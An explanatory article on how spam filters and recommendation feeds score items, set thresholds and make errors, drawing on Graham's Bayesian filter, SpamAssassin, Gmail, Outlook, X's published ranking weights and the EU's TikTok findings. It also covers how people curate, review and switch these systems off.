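# How spam filters, recommendation engines and similar software decide, and how people review, curate and switch them off

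## What it means for software to decide by score instead of by rule

A spam filter sorts incoming email into wanted and unwanted. A recommendation engine picks which few items from a large stock of videos, posts, songs or products a given person sees first. Both make far too many small decisions for anyone to make by hand, and for most of them nobody has written down the right answer. The program computes a score for each item and acts on that score. People can still edit the lists behind the program, check its decisions or shut it down, but each of these affects a different part of the process.

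### One email and one video feed

Suppose an email arrives with the subject line "URGENT: YOUR INVOICE" and one link, from an address that has never written to this recipient. The filter first extracts signals, which are properties a program can check, here the capitals, the new address, the link and the words. It combines them into a *score*, the number a system gives an item. The score might be an estimated probability of 0.93 that the message is spam. The system acts when the score is above a set *threshold*. If the threshold is 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. The recipient may later find it there and press "not spam", or may never look. The filter's operator (the company or person running it) can use the correction, or the lack of one, as data for the next version.

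A video feed goes through nearly the same steps. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and social media feeds, relays a common description of them. A quick first pass cuts perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. A model then scores each one by how engaging that user will probably find it, and a last pass adjusts the order based on how the items fit together. The signals are largely what this user and similar users have watched or liked before. The action is to show the video, and the feedback is whether the person watches it, skips it or likes it.

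After scoring, the filter compares a message's score with a fixed threshold, while the feed compares videos' scores with each other. A video can therefore lose its place when higher-scoring videos are added, even if nothing about it has changed.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to which software the EU's AI Act covers, treats a recommendation that takes effect automatically as a decision. On that reading, a feed that automatically plays its top video has made a decision, even though "recommending" a video sounds milder than marking an email as spam.

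### Three ways to treat an email

An *explicit rule* is a condition that a person wrote and that fully determines the outcome whenever a case meets it. For example, a block on one named sender stops every message from that address, whatever else the message contains. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, an engineering guide from Google, Zinkevich advises leaving such a rule alone even after a more sophisticated filter is introduced, because there is no point in having a model relearn what "blacklisted" means.

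A *heuristic* is a rough sign or shortcut that is right often enough to be useful but does not settle the case. "Subject line in capitals: two points" is one. The open-source filter SpamAssassin works with points like these. Each test that a message triggers adds to a total, and, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter declares the message spam once the total reaches a required figure, 5.0 by default. So an aunt who types in capitals gets through, and a stranger who types in capitals and also trips other tests worth three points does not. (SpamAssassin's documentation calls the tests "rules", but a two-point test settles nothing on its own.)

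Heuristics can be surprisingly effective. In *A Plan for Spam*, an early essay on statistical filtering, Graham (2002) found that the single word "click" identified 79.7% of the spam in his collection, while wrongly catching 1.2% of the legitimate mail. He spent about six months collecting such signs by hand. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and making the filter stricter also caught more legitimate mail.

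A *learned model* is a formula whose numbers come from a training program that fits them to past examples, rather than from a person. In the European Commission's example of spam detection, people label emails "spam" or "not spam", the program finds patterns that separate the two, and the finished filter applies those patterns to new mail. Given a million labelled messages, the program might settle on a weight of 1.37 for capital letters, a number that no person chose and that only those messages can justify.

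A filter can use the same signal in an explicit rule, a heuristic or a learned score. "Delete anything with a subject line in capitals" is an explicit rule, and a bad one. It deletes a message on that signal alone. If a person decides that capitals add two points to a message's spam score, that is a heuristic. If the software works out the number from data, for example 1.37 points, the score is learned.

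Real systems combine rules written by people with scores learned from data. In SpamAssassin, people write the tests and a training program sets the points for each one, though the points look like a person's rough guesses. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that version 3 uses a small neural network to set them, so as to keep both missed spam and wrongly flagged mail low. Zinkevich similarly suggests feeding old heuristics into a new model as inputs.

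Software that decides by a learned score usually compares that score with a threshold a person chose. Graham set his at 0.9. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google observe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that people often set such thresholds by hand, and that a threshold may stop being valid when the model retrains on new data. Suppose retraining lowers the score of a typical scam from 0.95 to 0.88. The scams now reach the inbox, even though nobody changed the threshold. Graham thought its exact placement hardly mattered, because few of his messages scored near the middle. That was true of his filter and his mail, but an operator can't count on it in general.

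People also still make some of the decisions behind feeds. The social network X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 and announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. But X also describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, such as likes and replies. Predicting that someone will probably reply doesn't determine how much a reply should count relative to a like, so somebody has to decide that, or at least choose the procedure that does. Most large platforms likewise rank mainly by predicted engagement, as *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports, and the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

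The legal boundary is also unclear. The European Commission's definition of an AI system excludes fixed human-written rules, classical heuristics, and learned systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. It isn't obvious whether a filter that only counts words would qualify as an AI system.

### Wrong verdicts, stand-in goals and loops

A *false positive* is a harmless item that the system treats as bad, such as a hospital's appointment letter in the spam folder. A *false negative* is a bad item that the system lets through, such as a fake parcel notice in the inbox. Lowering the threshold catches more fake notices but also sends more real letters to the spam folder, and raising it does the reverse. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Graham estimated that for most users, missing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam email. Mason's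 *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* accordingly recommends a threshold that makes false positives much rarer than false negatives. Graham added that a better filter's false positives are more dangerous, because people stop looking in the spam folder.

A feed's mistakes are harder to identify, because nobody has a list of the videos a person should have seen. Its operator therefore has to choose a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want from it, such as clicks in place of value. Zinkevich tells engineers to train on behaviour they can observe directly, such as whether the user clicked a link, and not to have the model work out whether the user is happy, because happiness is so hard to measure.

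The gap between what a score measures and what users value can be large enough to detect. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared the posts from accounts they followed with the posts in their algorithmic feed. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. People reply to what angers them, and a reply counts as engagement. In the experiments behind *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds ranked by users' own values differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. Survey answers are also only a proxy for what people want, since someone can value humility and still want to watch an argument.

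A *feedback loop* occurs when a system's outputs influence the behaviour it is later trained on. Zinkevich's example is an app store. People click the first app listed more often partly because it is listed first. A model trained on those clicks overrates the app and so keeps it first. Spam filters have a similar problem. Users can report only the spam that the filter missed, so their reports leave out everything it blocked. Zinkevich's remedy is to let about 1% of traffic through unfiltered to collect clean data, which means deliberately letting some spam reach users.

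### Right on average, without a reason for the single case

Sculley and colleagues remark that engineers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on data. So if someone could state in advance, for every possible email, a reason for the filter's decision that the sender would accept, they could write those reasons as rules and do without the model.

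Graham gives the numbers for one spam that his filter caught because of a single word. The filter combined the spam probabilities of the fifteen most telling words and arrived at 0.9027, just above his threshold. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" counted heavily against the message, while "shortest" and "mandatory" counted heavily in its favour. "Republic" scored high mainly because it appears in Nigerian scam letters. Without it, the other fourteen words give a result of about 0.09. Graham's method would replace it with another word, but that could raise the result to about 0.3 at most, still below the threshold.

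The verdict was correct. But if the same words had come in an honest letter from a trade office in the Czech Republic, the true explanation for the verdict would still be that one of them appears mostly in scams, and the trade office could reasonably reply that it has nothing to do with other people's letters. Graham noticed that such chance associations tend to push the score in the right direction, which is why the filter works so well over thousands of messages. That doesn't help someone whose legitimate message is misfiled, and these errors add up. A filter that misfiles one legitimate message in a thousand is 99.9% accurate on legitimate mail, but if a provider handles ten million legitimate messages a day, the filter misfiles ten thousand of them.

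A person can list the fifteen words that Graham's filter used to reach a verdict. Larger models mix their signals together so much that altering one input may shift the weights on all the others, which Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Deciding which signal "caused" a verdict is then partly a matter of convention.

Explicit rules aren't necessarily fairer than scores. "Your address is on our block list" is a complete reason, and although it is little comfort to someone whose address was listed by mistake, that person at least knows what to dispute.

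### What people can control, and who holds the control

*Curation* means human choices that shape many decisions at once, through labels, lists, weights or reserved slots (places in a feed that editors fill themselves). In *human review*, a person examines a single decision, before or after it takes effect. An *off-switch* is any way to stop a system, or one of its functions, while it is in use.

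| Control | Acts on | Usual holder | Example | Leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curation | Many decisions | Operator; a user, for their own account | An engineer lowers the weight on replies | The item that someone is complaining about today |
| Human review | One decision | A reviewer working for the operator | A moderator restores a deleted post | The score that the next similar post will get |
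| Off-switch | The whole system, or one function | Operator; a user, for some functions of their own account | A mail provider takes a faulty filter out of service | The fault itself, and the work that still needs doing |

When a system is switched off, something else has to do its work. This *fallback* may be a simple rule, a person or an older model. Returning to an earlier version of a model or program is called a *rollback*. For someone who turns off personal recommendations, the fallback is usually a *non-personalised feed*, whose order does not depend on predictions about that person. Often it shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

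In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its causal role. A person is "in the loop" if no decision can be made until they act, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but they can interrupt it. Baum and Laux also distinguish intervening in a decision before it takes effect from changing the process that produces later ones. In their view, being in the right position is not enough for oversight. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead people to approve decisions this way.

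Someone who has one of these powers may not have the others. A reviewer who moves the hospital's letter out of the spam folder changes the outcome for that letter only. The weights stay the same, so next month's letter will get much the same score unless the operator feeds the correction back into training. An engineer who shuts the filter down leaves the letter in the spam folder and lets all future spam into the inbox along with the legitimate mail. The person who tunes the weights may have no authority to stop the service.

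Users and regulators have less direct control, as a current dispute over TikTok illustrates. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that the app's video feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even where the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok's users already had a "not interested" button. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission considers such measures ineffective at reducing how often harmful content comes back, and wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and maintains that its users have direct control. The findings are not final. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in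 harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described them as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

The button's effect is disputed, but pressing it adds one more signal to the score, and TikTok decides how much weight that signal gets. The Commission can demand a different weighting and enforce the demand with a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue, but TikTok's engineers would have to make the change.

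## How spam filters decide

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Graham's 2002 spam filter, where nearly every number comes from counting words. SpamAssassin's developers set its point values to fit mail that a few volunteers have sorted by hand. Gmail and Outlook now use neural networks too large to work through by hand, but these also produce numbers, and somebody has to decide what action follows from them.

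### Graham's word counts

Graham started with two collections of mail, about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones. His program split every message into words, including the headers and formatting code that readers don't normally see, and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. It then gave each word a spam probability. When the collections are the same size, the formula for all but very common words comes down to this:

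spam count ÷ (spam count + 2 × good count)

Graham doubles a word's count in good mail to protect legitimate messages. Suppose a word occurs 180 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail. Without the doubling, its spam probability would be 180/190, or about 0.95. With the doubling, it is 180/200, or 0.90. Graham chose the doubling by trial and error. He used the same method to set the probabilities at 0.99 for a word found only in spam, 0.01 for one found only in good mail, and 0.4 for a word new to the filter. He reasoned that an unfamiliar word is probably fairly innocent, because spammers keep using the same words.

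When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5. It multiplies those probabilities together, does the same with one minus each probability, and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Three words are enough to show how it works. Say their probabilities are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.05:

- 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.04455
- 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.00095
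- 0.04455 ÷ (0.04455 + 0.00095) ≈ 0.98

That is above 0.9, so the filter treats the message as spam. In betting odds, the words are 99 to 1 for spam, 9 to 1 for spam and 19 to 1 against, which combine to about 47 to 1 for spam. Without the first word, the result would be only 0.32.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions, which Graham (2003) states in a note to *Better Bayesian Filtering*. It assumes that words occur independently of each other, and that a message is as likely to be spam as not before the filter examines its words. The first assumption is false. A letter that contains "madam" is likely to contain other scam vocabulary too, so the filter counts much the same evidence several times and gives a score near 0 or 1. This is probably partly why so few of Graham's messages scored in the middle. It also means a score of 0.98 doesn't imply that two in a hundred messages with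 that score are innocent.

The counting turned up signs of spam that Graham had missed in months of writing rules by hand. One was "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. The program also found words that suggested a message was legitimate. Words such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently" lowered a message's score as much as "unsubscribe" raised it, and "describe" had not occurred in any of his 4,000 spams. He had earlier kept a list of words, such as "Lisp" and his zip code, that let a message straight through. The new filter found those automatically, along with many others he hadn't thought of.

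On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and marked no legitimate messages as spam. A revised version missed even less spam, 4 of about 1,750 in a month, but it caught three legitimate messages that month. His total by then was five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, a figure he didn't trust because the sample was so small.

One of those errors came from the independence assumption. The revised filter treated a word in capitals as different from the same word in lower case, which usually helped. But when someone in Egypt wrote to Graham entirely in capitals, the filter counted the capitals in each word as separate evidence, and the letter looked like a Nigerian scam. Graham called this a bug, since writing in capitals is one feature of a message. His original, cruder filter would have let the letter through.

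### SpamAssassin's points

Apache SpamAssassin's tests look for features such as a greeting or a forged header. The *SpamAssassin score file* assigns 2.577 points to the DEAR_FRIEND test and 3.247 to MILLION_USD when all the program's optional checks are running. A message counts as spam at 5.0 points, so neither test is enough alone, but a message that triggers both gets 5.824.

The developers set the default points for every installation using mail from volunteers, who sort their own messages into spam and good mail, run the tests on them and send in the logs. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the instructions for version 3.1.0, about 15 people did this for roughly a million messages. People occasionally checked the logs for obvious mistakes, but the process was "largely a trust system". By version 3.3.0, Apache SpamAssassin put the number of volunteers at about 7.

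A program then looks for the points that sort this mail best. Up to version 3.0.0, this program was a genetic algorithm, which tries many lists of points, keeps those that make the fewest errors, and combines and varies them to make new lists. This took several hours even on a fast machine. In *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, Stern (2004) offered a replacement that took about 15 seconds.

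Stern's program is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, with a single artificial neuron. It takes the sorted messages one at a time, adds up the weights of the tests each message triggered, plus a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It then compares that number with the right answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail. If a spam message comes out at 0.3, the program slightly raises the weight of every test the message triggered. After 15 passes through the mail, it rescales the weights so that an output of 0.5 corresponds to SpamAssassin's threshold.

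Stern also made the program give extra weight to good mail that looks like spam. By default, it adds a good message to the training data once, plus two more times for each test the message triggers. A good message that triggers four tests appears nine times, so misfiling it counts more heavily against a set of points.

The developers used the perceptron only briefly. It "acted up", in their words, during the work on version 3.3.0, and they went back to the genetic algorithm. The score file's opening comment still lists a perceptron as the source of the scores, while Debian's *RESCORING SURVEY*, a set of instructions distributed with the program, describes a genetic algorithm. Whichever program generates the scores, the developers make the final decision. They post the proposed scores, argue about them, vote and adjust some by hand.

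According to the score file, the points are weighted to give roughly one false positive in 2,500 good messages at the threshold of 5.0. For someone who gets 100 good messages a day, that is one misfiled message every 25 days, or about fifteen a year. But this rate is a target for the volunteers' mail, and it could be considerably higher for someone who writes in another language or works in another trade.

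### Neural filters at Gmail and Outlook

In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen list several layers of defence that Gmail used in 2007: fixed rules, rules inferred by a learning program, a method for grouping similar messages, and a reputation score for each source of mail. Gmail calculated this score from how much spam and good mail the source had sent, based partly on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". If the score was very low, Gmail immediately labelled the message as spam. The Google engineers also wanted to be able to explain concisely why any message was classified as spam, and they named the multi-layer neural network as a traditional example of a classifier that doesn't allow this.

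Google adopted neural networks for Gmail's spam filter, eWeek reported in *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts* (2015). One weak point was the first step, which turns each word into numbers the network can use. Many systems look the word up in a fixed vocabulary, so if a spammer swaps in a lookalike letter or inserts an invisible character, the word is no longer on the list.

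RETVec, Google's replacement for that step, works from the spelling. It takes up to 16 characters of a word, writes each as 24 binary digits and passes the resulting 384 digits through a small network, which outputs 256 numbers. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the network on words from 157 languages, with random typos added, so that a misspelt word gets nearly the same numbers as the original. On ordinary text, models using RETVec were only about 1% more accurate than those using the alternatives. When a fifth of the words contained typos, they were up to 15% more accurate.

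After switching Gmail's classifier to RETVec, Google (2023) reported a 38% better spam detection rate, a 19.4% lower false positive rate and 83% less use of its specialised processors. The 38% figure probably describes the text classifier on its own. According to *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), Gmail as a whole was already blocking more than 99.9% of spam, so its overall detection rate could not have risen by 38%. Google didn't state the false positive rate before the change, so users can't work out from the 19.4% reduction how many legitimate emails Gmail still marks as spam.

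The newest layer is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) described one that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam. It blocked 20% more spam than before and processed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. When the older defences flag a risky message, a second new model evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses the protection to apply.

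Microsoft also uses language models in Defender for Office 365, which filters mail for business users of Outlook. In May 2025 it announced a language model that analyses every message classed as phishing. The 2026 product page advertises built-in language models that "detect attacker intent with 99.99% accuracy". Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if one message in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that never flags anything is also 99.99% accurate.

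Running a large language model on every message would be slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, 2026) lists delay and cost among the main obstacles to using such models against online abuse, along with the need for determinism, meaning that the same input should always get the same answer. These obstacles are a reason to let cheaper checks handle most messages and save the large model for the rest.

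Microsoft also uses a language model to tell administrators why a message they submitted was classified as spam, phishing, bulk mail or clean, a feature announced in *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability* (soumyamishra, 2025). These explanations answer the 2007 objection to neural networks only if they match what the classifier actually did, and an explanation can be fluent without being accurate.

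### Where to put the threshold

If a filter's score is a real probability, the right threshold follows from how bad the two kinds of error are. Let a missed spam cost 1 unit of annoyance and a misfiled good message cost *c* units. Take a message that is spam with probability *p*. Filing it as spam does harm only if it is good, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Letting it through does harm only if it is spam, so the expected cost is *p*. Filing is better when

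*p* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

If losing a good message is nine times as bad as seeing a spam, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if losing a good message is 99 times as bad, it is 0.99. Graham didn't derive his 0.9 this way, but his estimate that a lost message is roughly ten times as bad would give about 0.91. His doubled counts also lowered the spam scores, so his filter was less likely to block good mail than the threshold alone suggests.

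A single threshold can't suit every kind of bad mail. Taylor and colleagues point out that an advertisement is annoying, while a phishing message, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, can do severe damage. If missing a phishing message is as bad as losing a legitimate message, the filter should act on anything more likely than not to be phishing, even though it lets through an advertisement with the same score.

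All this assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of spam. Graham's scores don't quite mean that, and SpamAssassin's points aren't presented as probabilities. Graham complained that nobody, including the filter's developer, knows what such a score means. The practical solution is to try different thresholds on a collection of sorted mail and count the errors, which doesn't require knowing what a point means. But the answer applies only to the mail in that collection.

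### The spam folder as a safeguard

The harm a false positive does also depends on what the filter does with the message. Sending it to a spam folder instead of deleting it lowers *c*, because the decision can be reversed. An operator can therefore reasonably file a message as spam on evidence far too weak to justify deleting it. Leave Me Alone, which sells software for clearing out inboxes, reports that since November 2025 Gmail has rejected some bulk mail outright, so it doesn't reach even the spam folder.

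The safeguard works only if people check the folder, which is why Graham thought better filters made false positives more dangerous. Suppose a filter misfiles one good message in 500, and its user, who doesn't trust it, checks the folder and recovers 95% of the misfiled messages. That user loses one good message in 10,000. If a better filter misfiles only one in 2,500 but its user never checks the folder, that user loses four times as many.

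Gmail's users behaved much as Graham expected. In *How our spam filter works*, Jackson (2007), a Gmail product manager, recalls finding no legitimate mail in the spam folder and says, "I eventually just stopped looking there." Taylor and colleagues treat the fact that users rarely check the folder as a sign of the filter's precision. Later in the same paper they count it as a problem, because users who don't look can't report the filter's mistakes. Both can be true, but the first inference is weak because a legitimate message that nobody finds in the spam folder looks the same as correctly caught spam, both in the statistics and in the data for the next version.

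Google considered sorting the spam folder by score, which would have made it easier for users to find legitimate messages filtered by mistake. The engineers saw that this would also weaken the filter by helping spammers, who regularly send themselves test messages to see whether they get through.

### Why filters need retraining

Spammers read the same results as everyone else and adapt to them. If a filter catches a word, they misspell it, and if it lets through mail from a certain kind of sender, they try to become one. Graham compared most anti-spam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant bugs. He had more hope for filters that learn, because they can treat a misspelling like "c0mpany", which no honest company would write, as evidence of spam. But a filter can learn a new misspelling only from examples, after some of the new spam has reached people.

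SpamAssassin's score file still lists tests named after disguised spellings that spammers used to get past filters, such as P1LL, L0AN and C0MPANY. All three are now worth 0 points, presumably because they no longer catch enough spam to matter. Good mail changes slowly because nobody writes it to get past a filter, so the developers keep it longer than spam. For version 3.3.0, they used spam from the previous 6 months and good mail from the previous 38.

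A filter retrained only every few years cannot keep up with attacks that change quickly. Taylor and colleagues describe phishing campaigns whose sources and content can change hourly, so a filter has to learn from a small number of examples. The labels it learns from can also mislead it. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a program that counts every unreported message as good will learn that this kind of message is usually good. Google used various heuristics to choose which unreported messages to count as good.

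Graham's preferred defence was to give each user a separate filter, trained on that person's mail. Spammers can revise a message until it passes a copy of a public filter, but they can't do that with a million private ones. Personal filters can still miss spam that uses the same words as the user's real mail. Graham's let through offers of contract programming, for example.

### Whose mail gets misfiled

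An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of senders, as the letter from Egypt shows. Block lists of mail servers produce another kind of difference. Graham observed that they block mail from people who merely chose the wrong internet provider, whereas the legitimate mail a word filter blocks at least tends to read like spam.

Taylor and colleagues wanted Gmail's filter to work as well in Japanese as in English and found this surprisingly difficult, partly because in some languages it isn't clear where one word ends and the next begins. RETVec outperformed its rivals by more in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, which suggests that the older methods had been serving those languages worse. But that evidence comes from sorting product reviews and doesn't show how much legitimate Japanese mail a spam filter misfiles.

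The best-known dispute about spam filters is political. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) subscribed to candidates' mailing lists from more than a hundred email accounts. The share of campaign mail that Gmail sent to spam was about 59 percentage points higher for Republicans than for Democrats. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic mail to spam, by about 20 and 14 points respectively. Gmail's gap shrank sharply when the researchers moved messages from the spam folder back to the inbox.

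Republican committees took the Gmail result as evidence of deliberate suppression. They complained to the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed the complaint in 2023. The Republican National Committee also sued Google, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 and an amended version in 2024. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revived the accusation in a letter to Google's parent company. Google denies any political bias and attributes the filter's decisions largely to what users do with their mail.

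The study is good evidence that the filters treated the two parties' mail differently in accounts with little history, but much weaker evidence of why. Gmail's reputation scores depend partly on users' reports, and a campaign that mails many people who never signed up will get more of them. If one party's campaigns did this more often, a gap could appear even if the filter didn't use party as a signal. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the complaint rates. Even if that were the cause, the gap would still do harm, because a supporter who did sign up wouldn't see the message.

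It isn't clear how many of these verdicts were errors, because Google's engineers defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, and some users welcome a fundraising letter that others don't want. The engineers concluded that bulk mail needs a separate decision for each user. As of 2026, Microsoft classifies such mail separately from spam. According to its *MC1279093* (2026), Defender can move promotional messages to their own folder, and it learns from the messages that users move in or out.

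## How recommendation engines decide

Unlike a spam filter, which scores whatever mail arrives, a recommendation engine first has to find items to score, because running a large model on every recent post for every user would take far too long. X's "For You" feed is the easiest example to follow, since the company published parts of its code in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Much like the video feed described earlier, it gathers candidates, scores them and adjusts the order. It also filters out some posts before scoring and others afterwards.

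### Finding candidates

The first step grew out of the older idea of finding similar people or items. Suppose Ann and Ben gave high ratings to the same eight films, and Ann also loved a ninth that Ben hasn't seen. A program can recommend the ninth film to Ben without any information about its plot or cast. It can also compare items. If most customers who bought a certain tent also bought a certain stove, the program shows the stove to the next person who buys the tent. Engineers call both methods *collaborative filtering*. Neither works well for a new film or stove, because nobody has rated or bought it yet.

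X's current system, Phoenix, compares people with posts directly. As X describes it, one neural network turns a user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each post. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

A recommendation engine can represent each user and each post as a list of numbers, then score a pair by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results. With lists of three numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1, −0.3) and a football post at (0.8, 0, −0.2) score 0.72 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.78. The same user and a baking post at (−0.1, 0.9, 0.4) score −0.09 + 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.12, so the football post is the better candidate. The small demonstration model that X released in May 2026 uses lists of 256 numbers, none of which has a label such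 as "football". Training adjusts the numbers until users' lists match those of the posts they engaged with.

Phoenix looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a separate store supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Explicit rules then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing muted words.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of X's August 2026 code, reports that for one request the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and displays 35. The other 15 are spares, because a second set of filters removes spam, violent posts and deleted posts after the ranking. The system may also reorder posts so that advertisements appear only next to suitable content.

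Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others, so the system can store the scores for three minutes and reuse them. As a result, someone who refreshes the feed may get nearly the same posts again.

### From predictions to one score

For each candidate, the ranking model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

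score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

In spring 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights its recommendation algorithm gave to users' actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A report had a weight of roughly −369, according to the newsletter helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

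Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 4% chance of liking post A and a 6% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 10% and 2%. Leaving out all other actions, the scores are:

- Post A: (0.5 × 0.04) + (13.5 × 0.06) = 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83
- Post B: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.02) = 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32

Post A ranks higher than post B, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the model also predicts a 0.2% chance that the user will report post A, its score falls by 369 × 0.002 = 0.738 to about 0.09, and post B moves ahead. A predicted chance of 0.14%, or about one in 720, would make the two scores equal.

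The formula applies the weights to predictions of what this user will do, not to the likes or reports a post has already received. Many people misread this after X published new weights in August 2026. They divided the weight of a report by that of a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. With the August weights, the report term for an average post is less than half the size of the like term. The post in my 0.2% example would be very unusual.

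### What X still sets by hand

The "hand-engineered features" that X announced it had removed are signals that a person designed, such as how often the user has liked this author's posts in the past month. Twitter's 2023 system had hundreds of them, according to helloai. Phoenix uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes the user's recent actions as input and learns from data which patterns matter. In the May code, for instance, the model receives a post's age, and training determines how much that age counts for a given user, instead of the code adding a fixed bonus for new posts.

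Besides setting the weights, people still write the filters and decide which actions the model should predict. The January 2026 release had 15 of these actions, and the May code had 19. Both releases also included corrections that lower the scores of further posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it was using. Four of them have a counterpart in the 2023 figures:

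| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

In August, copying a link to share the post elsewhere had the highest positive weight of any ordinary action, at 20. Opening a photo or video had a weight of 0.05. Muting the author had a weight of −58.8, and pressing "not interested" −43.2.

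The August code also included the sizes of the corrections made after the weighted sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. Another step spreads similar posts apart, even if this moves a higher-scoring post down. There are also hand-made boosts, such as the one for mutual followers that Hutchinson (2026) reported in July in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*.

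The last filters are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts the user follows. X uses some very strict spam detectors when recommending strangers' posts, accepting that they wrongly flag more legitimate posts, but it doesn't hide a flagged post from the author's followers on that evidence alone. Followers may therefore still see and reply to a post that X has stopped recommending to everyone else.

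Operators can change these weights at any time. Mick, also with AI help, compared X's releases up to early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The weight of "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. Twitter had made similar changes in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first version of Twitter's list. The revised list halved that to 13.5.

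### Why the published code explains less than it seems to

X left the weights out of the January release "for security reasons". PPC Land found that it also left out the training data, the trained model and the advertising code. The May release added a small trained model and the advertising code, but not the weights. For these seven months, outsiders could read the formula but couldn't calculate a post's score.

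John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code X released in January "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He thinks such releases give a pretence of transparency because nobody can use them for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, couldn't reproduce the feed because he had the code to run the model but not the model itself. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever else its engineers do.

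The move to a single transformer makes this problem worse. A reader can find a preference that engineers write into the code, but Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, pointed out that no line of code shows a preference learned in training. He argued that Phoenix has learned to favour right-wing populist posts because they attract angry replies. That is plausible, but nobody could confirm or refute it from the January code.

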